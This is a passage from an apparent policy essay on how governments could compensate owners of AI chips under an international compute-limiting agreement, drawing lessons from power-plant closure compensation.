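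Governments do not have to agree on compensation before they start consolidating chips, though. They need common limits and deadlines, and inspections that each side trusts, but each can pay its own chip owners under its own law. They would have to agree that nobody may disguise a subsidy as compensation, but they would probably need few other shared rules on compensation.

A government can also limit its losses if the agreement fails by paying compensation in instalments. Suppose the chips keep 75% of their value, so American owners lose about $180 billion. Five yearly instalments would cost $36 billion each. If the agreement collapsed after the first year, the limits would end and the government would not owe the remaining $144 billion. Owners would dislike the uncertainty, but they would get their training capacity back. If the government had instead bought the chips outright, it would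 have spent the whole sum and might own chips it could sell only at a loss.

### Where chips are easier

Chips last only a few years, which works in a government's favour. Payments for existing chips could end within five or six years, while payments to LEAG may continue until 2042. A mistake in the compensation formula would also do harm for a shorter time.

Chips are easier to value than power plants because they come in standard models, but a government would still have to compare one model with another. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts every model to H100-equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit operations it performs per second. On this scale, one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. The measure is convenient, but it leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which matter a great deal for running AI models. Owners would mostly use their chips for that under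 the agreement, so a fixed payment per H100-equivalent would underpay some of them and overpay others. A list with a price for each chip model would be fairer and would not have to be very long.

Resale prices are a useful check for Nvidia's chips, but not for all of the world's AI computing capacity. Google owned about a quarter of that capacity at the end of 2025. It designs many of its own chips and only recently began selling them to other companies. For these chips, a government could start from what Google paid its suppliers, though that may be less than the chips would have sold for on the open market.

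Registration and negotiation would be faster because there are only a few large owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle could declare about 70% of the world's capacity in a few days from their own records. Deciding who should receive compensation may take longer where ownership is shared. Meta, for example, has a 20% share in two projects in Louisiana and Texas expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent the facilities when they open.

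With these differences taken into account, the lessons of the power-plant cases divide as follows:

| Lesson from power plants | For chips | Reason or change |
|---|---|---|
| Put the compensation formula into the law before closure | Transfers | Chips lose value too quickly for owners to wait ten years |
| Pay for broken promises, not for hopes of profit | Transfers | Expected AI profits are too large and uncertain to cover |
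| Require owners to drop their lawsuits in return for payment | Transfers | The largest owners can afford years in court |
| Adjust payments to later market prices | Needs changing | Compare rental income with a baseline fixed before the agreement |
| Buy closures at auction | Needs changing | Use auctions only for small, registered clusters |
| Give notice in place of cash | Needs changing | Delay the surrender of chips, but not the limits on training |
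| Take over the owner's future costs | Needs changing | Disposal is cheap, so take over leases and power contracts |
| Give owners a tradable quota of output | Fails as the main limit | A quota of total computing does not prevent one dangerous run |
| Charge customers through special bonds | Fails | Users of AI services can reduce their use or go elsewhere |
| Close existing assets and consider the problem solved | Fails | New chips could replace the old stock in under nine months |
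| Let one country go first | Fails | A rival could catch up in about six months |
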